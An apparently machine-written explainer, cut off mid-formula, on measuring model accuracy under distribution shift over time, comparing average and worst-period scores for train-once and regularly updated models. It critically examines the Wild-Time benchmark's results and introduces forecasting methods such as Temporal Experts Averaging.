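# Measuring accuracy when training and test data change over time: average or worst period, trained once or regularly updated

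## What is measured when training data and test data both change over time

A machine learning model learns from data collected up to some date and then makes predictions about data that arrive later. When the later data resemble the earlier data, accuracy at training time is a fair guide to accuracy in use. But when the data keep changing, no single figure describes the model's accuracy, because the result depends on which later periods the tester scores, whether the tester reports the average accuracy or the worst, and whether anyone updates the model along the way.

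The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program, alerts hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses reported too many of them. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, a new mix of patients may have caused the problem by making the model less accurate, though even correct alerts can overwhelm a ward in a pandemic.

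Change can also be slow. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* followed a model that predicts which children in an emergency department will be admitted to hospital. Its score was AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen admitted child above a randomly chosen child who was not admitted; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without updates, the score fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and after 2022 the model increasingly underestimated the risk for the children it rated as likely admissions. With weekly retraining, the score fell only from 0.851 to 0.838. Both results are correct, but they measure different ways of running the model.

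### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift means that training data and test data come from different joint distributions of inputs x and labels y. An input might be a patient's record, and its label a diagnosis that the model has to predict. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found half a dozen names for this idea, and contradictory definitions of the same name. They proposed a common vocabulary with three main terms.

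- **Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs, P(x), while the relation P(y | x) between input and label stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) has the example of a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then meets cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but it looks like nothing in the training data.
- **Label shift** is a change in how common each label is, P(y), while each label goes on producing the same kind of input, so that P(x | y) stays fixed. In a flu outbreak more patients have flu, but the symptoms of flu stay the same, as *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) points out. A cough is then stronger evidence of flu than it used to be, and a model with the old frequencies built in will miss cases.
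- **Concept shift** is a change in the relation P(y | x) itself. When psychiatrists revise the criteria for a mental illness, the same patient record can call for a different diagnosis.

We cannot tell from a fall in accuracy alone which of these happened. For example, a test that is right on 95% of healthy people and 60% of sick people has an accuracy of 91.5% if 10% of the people tested are sick. If the share of sick people rises to 40%, accuracy drops to 81%, although the test is as good on each group as before.

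Holzinger and Colletti (2026) note in *Drift Happens* that real data usually mix the three kinds of change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote in 2012 that researchers usually passed over the case in which the inputs and the relation change together. They thought it rarer than the other kinds and, more importantly, impossible to solve at the time. Some changes are also undetectable in principle from the inputs alone. In an example from *Dive into Deep Learning*, all cats count as dogs and all dogs as cats from tomorrow, but the pictures stay the same, so nobody could detect the change by looking at them. Measuring a model's accuracy on later data therefore requires collecting later labels and counting the errors.

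### Random splits and time-ordered splits

Testers traditionally count errors with a random split, in which they shuffle all the data, train on one part and test on the rest. With dated data, the model then trains on examples from the same months as the test examples and from later months. A random split therefore causes look-ahead leakage, which is any use of data from after the supposed training date to train, tune or choose a model. In a time-ordered split, every test example comes after all the training examples, as it would in use.

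The choice of split can change which method scores best. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) compared several detectors of attacks on electricity grids, using both shuffled and time-ordered data. On shuffled data, a neural network that used the current stretch of measurements and the four before it had the best score, 0.99 out of 1, against 0.95 for a method based on decision trees. In time-ordered tests, the network fell to 0.87 and the trees to 0.89. The drop came partly from real change in the data and partly from the loss of near-duplicates. Shuffling puts neighbouring stretches of the same recording on both sides of the split, which most helps a network that relies on sequence.

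Random splits are still useful within a single period because they provide a reference for accuracy on later data. Accuracy on held-out data from the training periods is called in-distribution accuracy, and accuracy on data from after training ended is called out-of-distribution accuracy. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2022) sorted Flickr photographs from 2004 to 2014 into ten labelled periods, with classes such as camera, bus and cosplay, and updated image classifiers period by period. One updating method scored 76.6% on held-out photographs from the current period and 74.3% on photographs from the next. The gap is small because one period is short. In a related experiment, a model trained on the first period scored 90% on that period and 82% on the tenth.

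Testing on the next period also lets the tester use all of the current period's data for training. When Lin and colleagues trained on all the labelled photographs from each period instead of 70% of them, the same updating method reached 77.1% accuracy on the next period.

### The accuracy table

With several training dates and test dates, the results form a table. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced this layout for models that learn one task after another. In it, entry R(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after training through task i. For dated data, periods replace tasks, so R(i,j) is the accuracy on period j of a model trained on data up to period i.

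Two invented methods, A and B, will show how much depends on which entries one uses. All scores are percentages of correct predictions.

| Method and last year of training data | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, year 3 | 90 | 84 | 66 |
| A, year 4 | | 89 | 70 |
| A, year 5 | | | 88 |
| B, year 3 | 80 | 78 | 76 |
| B, year 4 | | 80 | 77 |
| B, year 5 | | | 79 |

Moving one column to the right changes the test data but not the model, so the first row for A (90, 84, 66) shows one model's scores on three successive years. Moving one row down within the same method changes the training data but not the test data, so the year-6 column for A (66, 70, 88) shows three models' scores on the same year. Moving diagonally changes both but holds staleness constant, where staleness is the time between a model's last training data and the data it is tested on. With a staleness of one year,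 A scores 90, 89 and 88.

The first row alone doesn't show whether A's model had gone out of date or year 6 was harder to predict. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) argue in *Tracking Adaptation Time* that the usual comparison of in-distribution with out-of-distribution accuracy mixes up these two causes. The column shows that A scores 88 on year 6 once it has data from year 5, so year 6 is not especially hard. If the scores in the column had been 66, 66 and 67, new data would not have helped, and an owner would have had little reason to retrain.

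Iovine and colleagues express this as a ratio, the old model's accuracy on a period divided by the accuracy of a model trained on that period. The example has no model trained on year 6, but the year-5 model is a reasonable stand-in. The ratio is then 66/88, or 0.75, for A, and 76/79, or 0.96, for B. If each new model trains on all data so far, it has more data as well as newer data, and comparing models down a column cannot separate the two effects.

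The developer separately chooses how to train the model in each row. In standard training, also called empirical risk minimization (ERM), the developer picks the model that minimizes average loss, a measure of prediction error, over all the training data. An example from year 1 counts as much as one from year 5. In domain generalization, the developer divides the training data into groups, called domains, and trains the model to rely on patterns that hold in all of them, in the hope that these patterns will also hold in a group the model has never seen, such as next year's data. In continual learning, the developer updates an existing model on new data in sequence instead of retraining it from scratch. Much of the research on continual learning aims to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses accuracy on old data as it learns from new data.

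That history explains why the term "average accuracy" can be misleading. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use it for the average of the table's last row, which is the final model's accuracy on all the tasks it has already seen. For a model in use, the entries that matter are on the other side of the diagonal, where the test period is later than the training data.

Holzinger and Colletti filled in tables of this kind for American high-school yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, using models that had to tell male from female students. Their best convolutional networks, a design suited to images, averaged about 92.8% on the last period of training and about 79.0% over all later periods. A small network without built-in assumptions about images lost only 7.1 points, but it started from 69.3%. The convolutional networks lost more accuracy but were still far more accurate over the later periods as a whole.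 Their lead disappeared only at the widest gaps between training and testing, where every model came close to guessing.

### Scores for a model trained once

In the train-once protocol the developer trains one model on data up to period s and never touches it again. The tester scores it on every later period up to the last one, T. Two summaries are common:

Average accuracy = [R(s, s+1) + R(s, s+2) + … + R(s, T)] / (T − s)

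Worst-period accuracy = min{R(s, s+1), R(s, s+2), …, R(s, T)}

The average and the worst-year score both use a single row of the table. With s = 3 and T = 6, method A averages (90 + 84 + 66)/3 = 80 and has a worst year of 66. Method B averages 78, two points lower, but its worst year is 76, ten points higher.

The average is useful to an owner who will install the model once and wants as many correct predictions as possible over its whole life, with good years making up for bad ones. An owner who needs accuracy to stay above some floor every year needs the worst-period figure instead. For example, a hospital that would withdraw any model that falls below 75% could run B for all three years but A for only two.

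Both the average and the worst-period score depend on the test data as well as the method. The average gives each year the same weight, regardless of how many cases it has. If year 6 has twice as many cases as each of the other years, the share of correct predictions is 76.5% for A and 77.5% for B, which puts B above A instead of below it. If the test had ended after year 5, A would have had both the higher average (87 against 79) and the higher worst-year score (84 against 78). Adding a period to the test can lower the worst-period score but never raise it, so the worst scores from a three-year test and a ten-year test are not comparable. The worst-period score is also more exposed to sampling error than the average because it rests on data from one period.

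### Scores for a model that is updated

A score from a single training cut-off can be unusually high or low. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* reports a score of 0.80 for one cut-off at 75% of the data. It also reports tests at eight cut-offs, each using a new model trained on all earlier data and tested on the next block. The mean score across these tests was 0.88 and the worst was 0.77, so the 0.80 from the single test was near the bottom of the range rather than typical.

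The updated protocol uses many cut-offs in the same way. The developer updates the model at the end of each period, and the tester scores each version on the K periods that follow, where K is the horizon. The K scores of one version form a window. If n cut-offs have a complete window, the two summaries are:

Average accuracy = (1/nK) Σᵢ [R(i, i+1) + … + R(i, i+K)]

Mean of window minima = (1/n) Σᵢ min{R(i, i+1), …, R(i, i+K)}

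The sums run over the n cut-offs i. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of dated prediction tasks, calls the protocols Eval-Fix (trained once) and Eval-Stream (updated). It uses "worst-time performance" for both the minimum of a single row and the second formula, although the second formula gives an average of one minimum per version, not a single worst result.

With yearly updates and K = 1, each window holds one score, so the two formulas give the same number. Method A scores 90, 89 and 88, a mean of 89. Method B scores 80, 80 and 79, a mean of 79.7. Their lowest scores are 88 and 79. For an owner who always retrains yearly, the mean is the accuracy to expect in a typical year, and the lowest score is the accuracy in the worst year on record. A scores higher on both by about nine points. Its collapse in year 6 does not appear because no model here is more than a year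 old. An evaluation that assumes prompt updates does not measure accuracy when an update is late.

Setting K = 2 restores some of that. The year-5 cut-off is excluded because there is no year 7 to complete its window. A's two remaining windows are (90, 84) and (89, 70), and B's are (80, 78) and (80, 77).

| Score with K = 2 | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 83.25 | 78.75 |
| Mean of window minima | 77 | 77.5 |
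| Lowest single score | 70 | 77 |

The average suits an owner who keeps each version for two years and cares about the total number of correct predictions. A is clearly better on this measure. The mean of window minima shows how low accuracy typically falls before a new version arrives, and the two methods are practically tied on it. The lowest single score suits an owner who cannot tolerate one bad year, and B leads by seven points. A's mean of window minima is 77 because a good window, with a minimum of 84, offsets a bad one, with a minimum of 70. An owner who required at least 75% accuracy and looked only at this mean would approve both methods, but A would fall below 75% in year 6.

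The horizon should match the real interval between updates, including any delay in collecting labels. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) compared several intervals in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*. They trained a model on emergency visits to a hospital in Western Australia from 2016 and 2017, and tested it in every quarter from 2018 to 2023. They compared it with versions retrained every quarter and every half-year. If a period is one quarter, quarterly retraining corresponds to K = 1, half-yearly retraining to K = 2, and the model without updates to a single cut-off with K = 24. Yao and colleagues point out that, in general, the train-once protocol is the updated protocol with a single cut-off and a horizon that reaches the end of the data.

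The correspondence is not exact when K is larger than 1, because the windows overlap. In the example with K = 2, year 5 counts twice, once for the year-3 model and once for the year-4 model. An owner who updates every two years would use only one of these models. If the updates fall at the end of years 3 and 5, A scores 90, 84 and 88 in years 4, 5 and 6. If the update falls at the end of year 4 instead, A scores 70 in year 6, even with the same two-year interval.

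## Wild-Time: six prediction tasks scored under both protocols

Yao and colleagues built Wild-Time to compare training methods on real, dated data that had changed naturally over the years. Many earlier benchmarks for continual learning used artificial changes, such as transforming the same handwritten digits differently for each task. Yao and colleagues defined average and worst-period accuracy for both the train-once and the updated protocol, so readers can use their results to check how often the two measures favour different methods on the same data.

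### Datasets and cut-offs

Wild-Time has five datasets but six tasks, because two tasks use the same hospital records. The dates in the table are for the train-once protocol.

| Task | What the model predicts | Training data | Test data | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | Whether a school portrait shows a male or female student | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013, by year | 37,189 |
| FMoW-Time | Which of 62 land uses a satellite image shows | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017, by year | 141,696 |
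| MIMIC-Readmission | Whether a patient returns to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019, in two blocks | 270,617 |
| MIMIC-Mortality | Whether a patient dies in hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019, in two blocks | 270,617 |
| HuffPost | Which of 11 news categories a headline belongs to | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018, by year | 63,907 |
| arXiv | Which of 172 subject categories a research paper belongs to, from its title | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022, by year | 2,057,952 |

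The MIMIC records come from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, and the input is a list of each patient's diagnosis and treatment codes. Admission dates are given only to within three years to protect patients' privacy, so a period in these two tasks is a three-year block. In the arXiv data, a paper belongs to the year of its latest update, so some titles are older than their period.

The training cut-off for FMoW-Time (FMoW is short for Functional Map of the World) is uncertain. In the main text of Yao and colleagues' paper, the training data run up to 2015, but the yearly image counts in the appendix add up to the stated totals only if training stops in 2012. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses a third split, with training data up to 2014 and test data from 2015 to 2017. Yao and colleagues' software lets the user set the cut-off, so two papers can easily report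 accuracy on "FMoW-Time" for different test years.

Yao and colleagues chose datasets in which the change occurred naturally and accuracy fell clearly but gradually between the training and test periods. An earlier version of the benchmark had seven datasets, but they later dropped two that didn't meet these requirements. One was about how strongly candidate drugs bind to their targets. The correlation between predicted and true strength was 0.724 when the training data included the test years and 0.357 when it did not, but most of the loss came suddenly in 2017. The other was about rainfall and snowfall, and its corresponding accuracies were 47.56% and 46.08%, too close to count as a drop.

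Because of the second rule, Wild-Time cannot be used to estimate how common large drops are. An earlier benchmark, *WILDS* (2020), includes a test on Yelp reviews that would probably have failed the rule. Models trained on reviews written up to 2013 were less accurate on later reviews than models trained on reviews from 2014 to 2019, but by at most 3.1% in any year.

Some of the chosen datasets follow the third rule only loosely. Accuracy on Yearbook goes up and down, and models do better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986, although the later portraits are further from the training data. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that some sudden changes remain in the benchmark. They also did not separate covariate shift from concept shift.

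### The thirteen methods

The baseline is standard training (ERM), which ignores dates. Yao and colleagues compared it with twelve other methods.

Four of the methods come from continual learning. Fine-tuning continues training the model on each new period. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does the same but limits changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier periods. Synaptic intelligence (SI) also protects important parameters, using a running estimate of each one's importance. A-GEM stores up to 1,000 old examples and adjusts each update so that the model stays accurate on them.

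Five methods aim at patterns that hold across domains:

- CORAL-T penalizes differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the features that the model computes.
- GroupDRO-T minimizes the loss on whichever domain has the highest loss.
- IRM-T looks for a single predictor that works well in every domain.
- Mixup trains on blends of pairs of examples.
- LISA also trains on blends, but only of examples with the same label.

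The letter T marks a method adapted to timestamped data. CORAL, GroupDRO and IRM need data divided into domains, but a stream of photographs or headlines has no natural divisions. Yao and colleagues therefore slid a window along the training periods and treated the data in each window as one domain. With seven years of data and a three-year window, this gives five overlapping domains.

Overlapping windows sometimes lowered accuracy. On FMoW-Time, GroupDRO-T's worst-year accuracy was 36.60% with overlapping windows and 45.50% with separate ones. Yao and colleagues used overlapping windows throughout because this gave better results on most of the other tasks, so the main comparison understates how accurate GroupDRO-T can be on satellite images.

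The last three methods are SimCLR, SwaV, and stochastic weight averaging (SWA). SimCLR and SwaV first learn image features without labels, so they apply only to the two image tasks. SWA averages the model's parameters from several points in one training run.

Within each task, all methods used the same type of network. Yao and colleagues tuned each method's settings on held-out examples from the training periods, which avoids look-ahead leakage at this step. They trained every model three times with different random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training) and reported the mean and standard deviation.

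### How much accuracy standard training lost

Wild-Time's in-distribution figure is the average over all training periods, and its out-of-distribution figure is the average over the test periods. These results are for standard training, with the standard deviation over the three seeds in brackets. The MIMIC-Mortality figures are AUROC multiplied by 100 instead of accuracy, because deaths are much rarer than survivals.

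| Task | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 97.99 (1.40) | 79.50 (6.23) | 18.49 |
| FMoW-Time | 58.07 (0.15) | 54.07 (0.25) | 4.00 |
| MIMIC-Readmission | 73.00 (2.94) | 61.33 (3.45) | 11.67 |
| MIMIC-Mortality | 90.89 (0.59) | 72.89 (8.96) | 18.00 |
| HuffPost | 79.40 (0.05) | 70.42 (1.15) | 8.98 |
| arXiv | 53.78 (0.16) | 45.94 (0.97) | 7.84 |

The mean drop is 11.5 points. Dividing each drop by the in-distribution score gives an average relative drop of 14.6%. Neither figure matches the average drop of 20% given in the paper's abstract.

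On Yearbook and MIMIC-Mortality, results vary much more between seeds after the cut-off than before it. The three Yearbook models were almost equally good on portraits from the training years (a standard deviation of 1.4 points) but differed widely on later ones (6.2 points). Validation on past data could not have shown which model would stay accurate on later portraits.

A small drop can result from low accuracy on the training years rather than high accuracy on later ones. On arXiv, fine-tuning fell only from 51.42% to 50.31%, partly because it scored lower than standard training on the training years. Fine-tuning ends with the most recent papers, so the model may have lost some accuracy on titles from 2007 or 2008, which count as much in the in-distribution average as titles from 2016. Its 50.31% on later papers was still better than standard training's 45.94%.

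### Best by average and best by worst period

In five of the six tasks, one method has the highest average accuracy after the cut-off and another has the highest worst-period accuracy.

| Task | Best by average | Its average | Its worst period | Best by worst period | Its average | Its worst period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | SWA | 84.25 (3.06) | 67.90 (4.34) | Fine-tuning | 81.98 (1.52) | 69.62 (3.38) |
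| FMoW-Time | ERM | 54.07 (0.25) | 46.00 (0.79) | SWA | 54.06 (0.23) | 46.01 (0.78) |
| MIMIC-Readmission | EWC | 66.40 (0.09) | 64.69 (0.01) | EWC | 66.40 (0.09) | 64.69 (0.01) |
| MIMIC-Mortality | CORAL-T | 77.98 (2.57) | 64.81 (10.8) | GroupDRO-T | 76.88 (4.74) | 71.40 (6.84) |
| HuffPost | Mixup | 71.18 (1.17) | 68.89 (0.38) | SWA | 70.98 (0.05) | 69.52 (0.10) |
| arXiv | EWC | 50.40 (0.11) | 48.18 (0.18) | Fine-tuning | 50.31 (0.39) | 48.19 (0.41) |

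Two of the five disagreements, on FMoW-Time and arXiv, are negligible because the two methods' worst-period scores differ by only 0.01 points. The FMoW-Time disagreement also disappears on the project website's leaderboard (Wild-Time, *A benchmark for in-the-wild distribution shift over time*), which has different figures for this task. Standard training leads SWA there both on average (51.99 against 50.59) and in the worst year (48.79 against 47.15).

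The other three need to be compared with the spread over seeds. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of the difference between two methods is √((s₁² + s₂²)/3), where s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. A difference smaller than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance, and with only three runs per method, even a somewhat larger one is weak evidence.

On Yearbook, SWA leads fine-tuning by 2.3 points on average (standard error 2.0), but fine-tuning leads SWA by 1.7 points in the worst year (standard error 3.2). Neither lead is reliable given the size of the standard errors. Although the winner differs between the two measures, the same four methods (SWA, LISA, fine-tuning and A-GEM) take the top four places on both.

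The rankings by average and by worst block differ most on MIMIC-Mortality. CORAL-T is first by average but sixth of eleven by worst block, 6.6 points behind GroupDRO-T, though the standard error of that difference is 7.4 points. The other ten methods are in the same order on both measures, so the disagreement comes entirely from CORAL-T. Its scores are also odd. With only two test blocks, its score on the better one must be twice its average minus its worst, or 91.15. That is higher than the 88.77 it scored on data from its own training periods, and no other method comes close to 91 on either block.

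On HuffPost, SWA leads mixup by 0.63 points in the worst year, with a standard error of 0.23. This difference is small, but it is the clearest worst-period difference of the five. Mixup's 0.20-point lead on average is much less certain, with a standard error of 0.68, so SWA may well be better on both measures.

Wild-Time therefore has no clear case in which one method is best on average and another is best in the worst period. When a dozen methods score within a few points of each other, random variation will often put different ones at the top of the average and worst-period rankings. An owner who needs accuracy to stay above a strict minimum would still have to choose a method on this evidence, and on Yearbook would have a slight reason to prefer fine-tuning, though results from new random seeds could reverse that preference.

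No method beats standard training on more than three of the six tasks by average accuracy, but fine-tuning, SI and A-GEM each beat it on four by worst-period accuracy. For each of these methods, the extra task is HuffPost or Yearbook, and some of the wins are tiny. For example, fine-tuning's accuracy in its worst year on HuffPost is 68.91%, against 68.71% for standard training.

GroupDRO-T trains the model to do well on the worst time window in the training data, which need not resemble the worst future year. Its worst-period accuracy was lower than that of standard training in every task except MIMIC-Mortality. On arXiv, its accuracy in the worst year was 37.18%, compared with 44.09% for standard training.

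Worst-period figures are hard to compare across tasks because the number of test periods varies widely. For standard training, the worst period is 16.4 points below the average on Yearbook and 1.7 points below it on HuffPost. Yearbook portraits may have changed more, but the Yearbook figure is also the lowest of 43 yearly scores, while the HuffPost figure is the lowest of three. Each Yearbook score is based on about 500 portraits, so it can vary by about two points in either direction by chance, and the lowest of 43 such scores will tend to be low partly for that reason.

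### How the cut-off dates increased the drop

To choose a cut-off, Yao and colleagues ran standard training with every cut-off that put between 40% and 80% of the periods in the training data. They kept the one with the largest gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

This makes sense for a benchmark meant to be difficult, but it means the drops in the table above are the largest that Yao and colleagues could find. A typical cut-off would give a smaller drop. The effect is probably strongest on Yearbook, which had about 34 possible cut-offs, compared with three for HuffPost and two for the MIMIC tasks.

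Iovine and colleagues reran Yearbook with the official software and tested the models after every year of training data. Averaged over all these cut-offs, standard training scored 94.7% in-distribution and 91.8% out-of-distribution, a gap of 2.9 points instead of 18.5. The lowest out-of-distribution score was 70.3%. Another of their models, which combined a classifier for data streams with features learned without labels, had its widest gap around 1970, where accuracy fell from about 99% to 77%. Wild-Time's cut-off is at the end of 1970.

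Selection does not explain the whole difference between 2.9 and 18.5 points. Yao and colleagues tested a single model on portraits up to 43 years newer than its training data, while Iovine and colleagues updated their models every year. An owner who installs a model once and keeps it for decades faces something like the larger gap if hairstyles change greatly just after installation. The smaller gap is a much better guide for an owner who updates every year.

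Yao and colleagues also used labels from the test periods to choose the cut-offs. No method trained on those labels or used them to choose its settings, so this is not look-ahead leakage in the usual sense. But the cut-offs chosen were those where standard training's performance dropped most, so any bad luck in those runs counts against standard training and in favour of its competitors.

### The mixed-split control

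To find out whether the drops came from the models being out of date or from harder data, Yao and colleagues trained a second set of models on data from all periods, including the test periods, and tested them on the later data, a setup they call the mixed split. If the later examples were simply harder, these models should also do badly.

On five tasks they did much better than models trained only on the past. With standard training, average accuracy on later data changed as follows.

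| Task | Trained on the past only | Trained on all periods | Share of the drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 79.50 | 94.57 | 82% |
| FMoW-Time | 54.07 | 57.80 | 93% |
| MIMIC-Mortality | 72.89 | 91.00 | 101% |
| HuffPost | 70.42 | 78.11 | 86% |
| arXiv | 45.94 | 52.12 | 79% |
| MIMIC-Readmission | 61.33 | 57.18 | none |

The Yearbook row uses the standard training result from the main comparison. Yao and colleagues' version of the table gives 81.98% for models trained on the past, but that is the fine-tuning result. The correction increases the improvement from 12.6 to 15.1 points.

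These figures suggest that staleness is the main cause of the drop on five tasks, but they probably overstate its effect, because the models trained on all periods also had more data. It is also unclear from the description whether the test included examples the model had trained on. In the main experiments, the test set is every example from the later periods. If that was true here, up to 90% of the test examples could have been in the training data.

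Iovine and colleagues explain the fall around 1970 differently. Their model was about 90% as accurate as one trained on the test years. If its 77% accuracy is 90% of what was possible, a model trained on those years would have reached about 86%, and harder portraits would account for 13 of the 22 lost points. The mixed split may give a different result because a model trained on all periods has more training data, with decades of portraits to learn from.

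On MIMIC-Readmission, the control had the opposite result. Models trained on all periods were less accurate than models trained on the past, by 4.2 points on average and 4.6 points in the worst block. Yao and colleagues report large gaps on all tasks and conclude that difficulty does not cause the drops, but their readmission figures do not support that conclusion. Later records may be harder to predict, or the reversal may be chance. The standard deviation for models trained on the past was 3.45 points, and Yao and colleagues give none for the mixed split.

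Another reason to distrust the readmission scores is that a rule that ignored the patient's record may have matched or beaten all eleven methods scored on that task. Wild-Time does not include such a rule as a baseline. In a separate experiment, Yao and colleagues trained every method on 30% of each training period's data instead of 90%. Mixup and LISA then both scored 30.29% in their worst block, with no variation over the three seeds. This would happen if the models gave the same answer for every patient in the block. The opposite answer would then have been right for 69.71% of the patients. EWC, the best method in the main comparison, scored 64.69% in one block and about 68.1% in the other.

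### The updated protocol

For the updated protocol, Yao and colleagues set the horizon K to ten years for Yearbook, six for FMoW-Time and arXiv, and three for HuffPost.

For the MIMIC tasks, the horizon is three years, which is a single block. The average and the minimum are therefore the same, and Yao and colleagues report only averages. As a result, the task on which the two measures differ most under the train-once protocol has no separate worst-case score under the regularly updated protocol.

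For the remaining tasks, Yao and colleagues plot average and worst accuracy for each cut-off but give no table of overall scores. The curves let a reader see in which years a method would have failed. But the paper defines the mean of window minima without giving it as a number for any method, so we cannot check from the paper whether the methods that are best by average are also best by this measure.

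The formula adds up the scores for every period and divides by the number of periods times K, but the last K periods have fewer than K periods after them, so some of the scores do not exist. For HuffPost, with seven years and K = 3, only 15 of the 21 scores exist. Anyone who programs the formula as printed, with missing scores counted as zero, would get averages that are too low. A model with 90% accuracy in every year would average 64.3% on HuffPost and 84.1% on Yearbook, which has 84 years and K = 10. In a diagram in the published appendix, the last cut-off is K periods before the end, which solves the problem, and the curves appear to follow the diagram.

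The protocols are also difficult to compare because they use different amounts of training. The table shows the number of training steps, each of which adjusts the model once on a small batch of examples. The last column gives the total number of steps an updated model has taken by the time it reaches the train-once cut-off.

| Task | Steps in the train-once protocol | Steps per period in the updated protocol | Total at the same cut-off |
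|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 3,000 | 100 | 4,100 |
| FMoW-Time | 3,000 | 500 | 5,500 |
| MIMIC tasks | 3,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| HuffPost | 6,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| arXiv | 6,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

An updated Yearbook model has had only 100 training steps after its first year and does not reach 3,000 until its thirtieth. Low accuracy at the early cut-offs can therefore result from too little training, regardless of how the portraits changed. On the MIMIC tasks, the updated model has had a third as much training as the train-once model at the same cut-off. A difference in accuracy between the two protocols could come from the updates, the shorter gap between training and test data, or the number of training steps.

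In the train-once results on arXiv, standard training used at most 38% of the training data. It ran for 6,000 steps of 64 titles each, which cover 384,000 titles, while the training data contain more than a million. With a full pass through the data, both its accuracy and its drop might have been different.

### How well standard training holds up

Yao and colleagues concluded that no existing method was consistently more robust to change over time than standard training under either protocol, though for the protocol with regular updates the evidence is only in the curves. They think continual learning did poorly because most of its methods aim to preserve accuracy on old data, while Wild-Time tests accuracy on new data.

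The conclusion is better supported than the size of the drops. Standard training was not the best method on most tasks, but no other method beat it on every task, even at cut-offs chosen to make standard training look bad. *Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) also found no consistent winner on four of the five datasets.

The choice of method can matter a lot on a given task, even though no method wins consistently across tasks. Yao and colleagues repeated some of the train-once tests with other networks. On arXiv, fine-tuning beat standard training with all three language networks, by 3.5 to 4.5 points. On FMoW-Time, it did worse than standard training with all three image networks, by 7 to 10 points. These differences are far larger than the spread over seeds. Yao and colleagues plausibly suggest that fine-tuning does better on arXiv because it favours the most recent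 periods, which helps when change is gradual.

In Wild-Time's results, all four continual-learning methods beat all five domain-based methods on both arXiv and MIMIC-Readmission. The paper's summary wrongly states that continual learning did worse than the domain-based methods on every task except Yearbook.

The experiment with less training data adds little support for standard training. Mixup was slightly more accurate than standard training on Yearbook (77.31% against 77.05%) and clearly more accurate on FMoW-Time (53.77% against 50.63%), although Yao and colleagues report that standard training still outperformed the alternatives. On HuffPost, every method's accuracy on later headlines was below 16%, not far above the 9% expected from random guessing among 11 categories.

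## Methods that forecast future data, compared with the most recent model

Methods for temporal domain generalization, which some papers call evolving domain generalization, are designed to learn the trend across past periods and extrapolate it, so that a model suits next year's data without retraining. None of the thirteen methods in Wild-Time is designed to do this.

Suppose the best weight for one input of a model has been 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 over the last three years. The most recent model would still use 1.0 next year, while a forecasting method would use about 1.2. The most recent model is the natural baseline, because anyone who updates a model regularly already has it.

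### Forecasting instead of retraining

*FreKoo++* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the task. In the ordinary version, periods are evenly spaced and the aim is high accuracy in the next one. In the continuous version, the spacing can vary and the method must supply a model for any future date. Neither version allows data from the future. Domain adaptation, a related field, does need unlabelled examples from the target period, as *Evolving Domain Generalization* (2022) points out.

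Forecasting works only if the past contains a usable trend. *Foresee What You Will Learn* (2023) assumes that the same pattern of change leads from each period to the next, and gives tomorrow's stock market as a case where this assumption is unlikely to hold.

GI (gradient interpolation, 2021) takes the date as an extra input and uses a straight-line approximation to extend the model slightly into the future. LSSAE, from *Generalizing to Evolving Domains with Latent Structure-Aware Sequential Autoencoder* (2022), compresses the data into hidden variables and models how they change over time. It did worse than standard training on some periods of an artificial dataset with a sudden change, perhaps because it learns one pattern from the whole history. DRAIN, from *Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks* (2022), predicts the weights of the next period's model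 from those of past models.

Predicting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computation, so two later methods, EvoS and W-Diff, adjust only part of the model. According to *BayesTTA* (2025), EvoS tracks how the statistics of the model's features change over time, and W-Diff generates the weights of the final classifier with a diffusion model, the kind used in many image generators.

In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) left DRAIN and GI out of their main comparison because both methods have trouble extrapolating beyond the near future. They trained one network on millions of artificial datasets in which the causes of the label shift over time, so that it could recognize and continue similar shifts in a new table of data without forecasting weights. On 18 datasets, eight of them artificial, its accuracy was 0.744, compared with 0.688 for the strongest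 competitor.

### How Temporal Experts Averaging works

*Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (Liu, Miller and colleagues, 2025) introduced Temporal Experts Averaging (TEA), which forecasts only a few numbers and uses them to mix past models. TEA has five steps.

1. Train a base model on all past data with standard training.
2. Fine-tune it on one period at a time, starting with the most recent and working backwards, with a penalty on large changes to important weights. Average five snapshots from each period's fine-tuning to get an "expert" for that period.
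3. Subtract the base model's weights from each expert's. Use principal component analysis to find the few directions in which the experts differ most (Liu and colleagues used up to ten), so that each expert becomes a point with a few coordinates.
4. Treat each coordinate as a time series and forecast its next value with ARIMA, a standard statistical method.
5. Average the experts' weights, giving more influence to experts near the forecast point.

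If expert i is at distance dᵢ from the forecast point and the farthest expert is at distance d_max, its share of the average is

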